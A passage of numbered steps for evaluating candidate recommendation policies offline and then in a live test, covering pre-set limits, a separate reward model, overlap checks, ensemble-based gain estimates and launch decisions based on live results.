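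3. Write down the number of queries allowed, the gain a candidate needs, the largest acceptable share of unsupported choices, and what happens if the ensemble's members disagree. If the team sets these limits later, a favourite candidate can influence them.
4. Train the candidates against a separate reward model. Use the monitoring traffic to decide when to stop and which saved version to keep.
5. Fix each finalist exactly as it will run. ByteDance's training raises the average score of sampled slates, but the live system shows the likeliest of 32, so a higher training average need not mean better pages for users.
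6. Measure overlap before looking at any score. Send candidates beyond the limit to a small live test, or drop them if a failure would do serious harm.
7. For the remaining candidates, compute the gain over the live policy within each member of the ensemble. Where the final random traffic has enough matches, use it to correct the predictions. Tell the engineers only whether each candidate passed.
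8. Start the live test with enough traffic to catch a large loss, then expand it until it can measure the gain the company hopes for. Base the launch decision on the live result, even if the judge disagrees.
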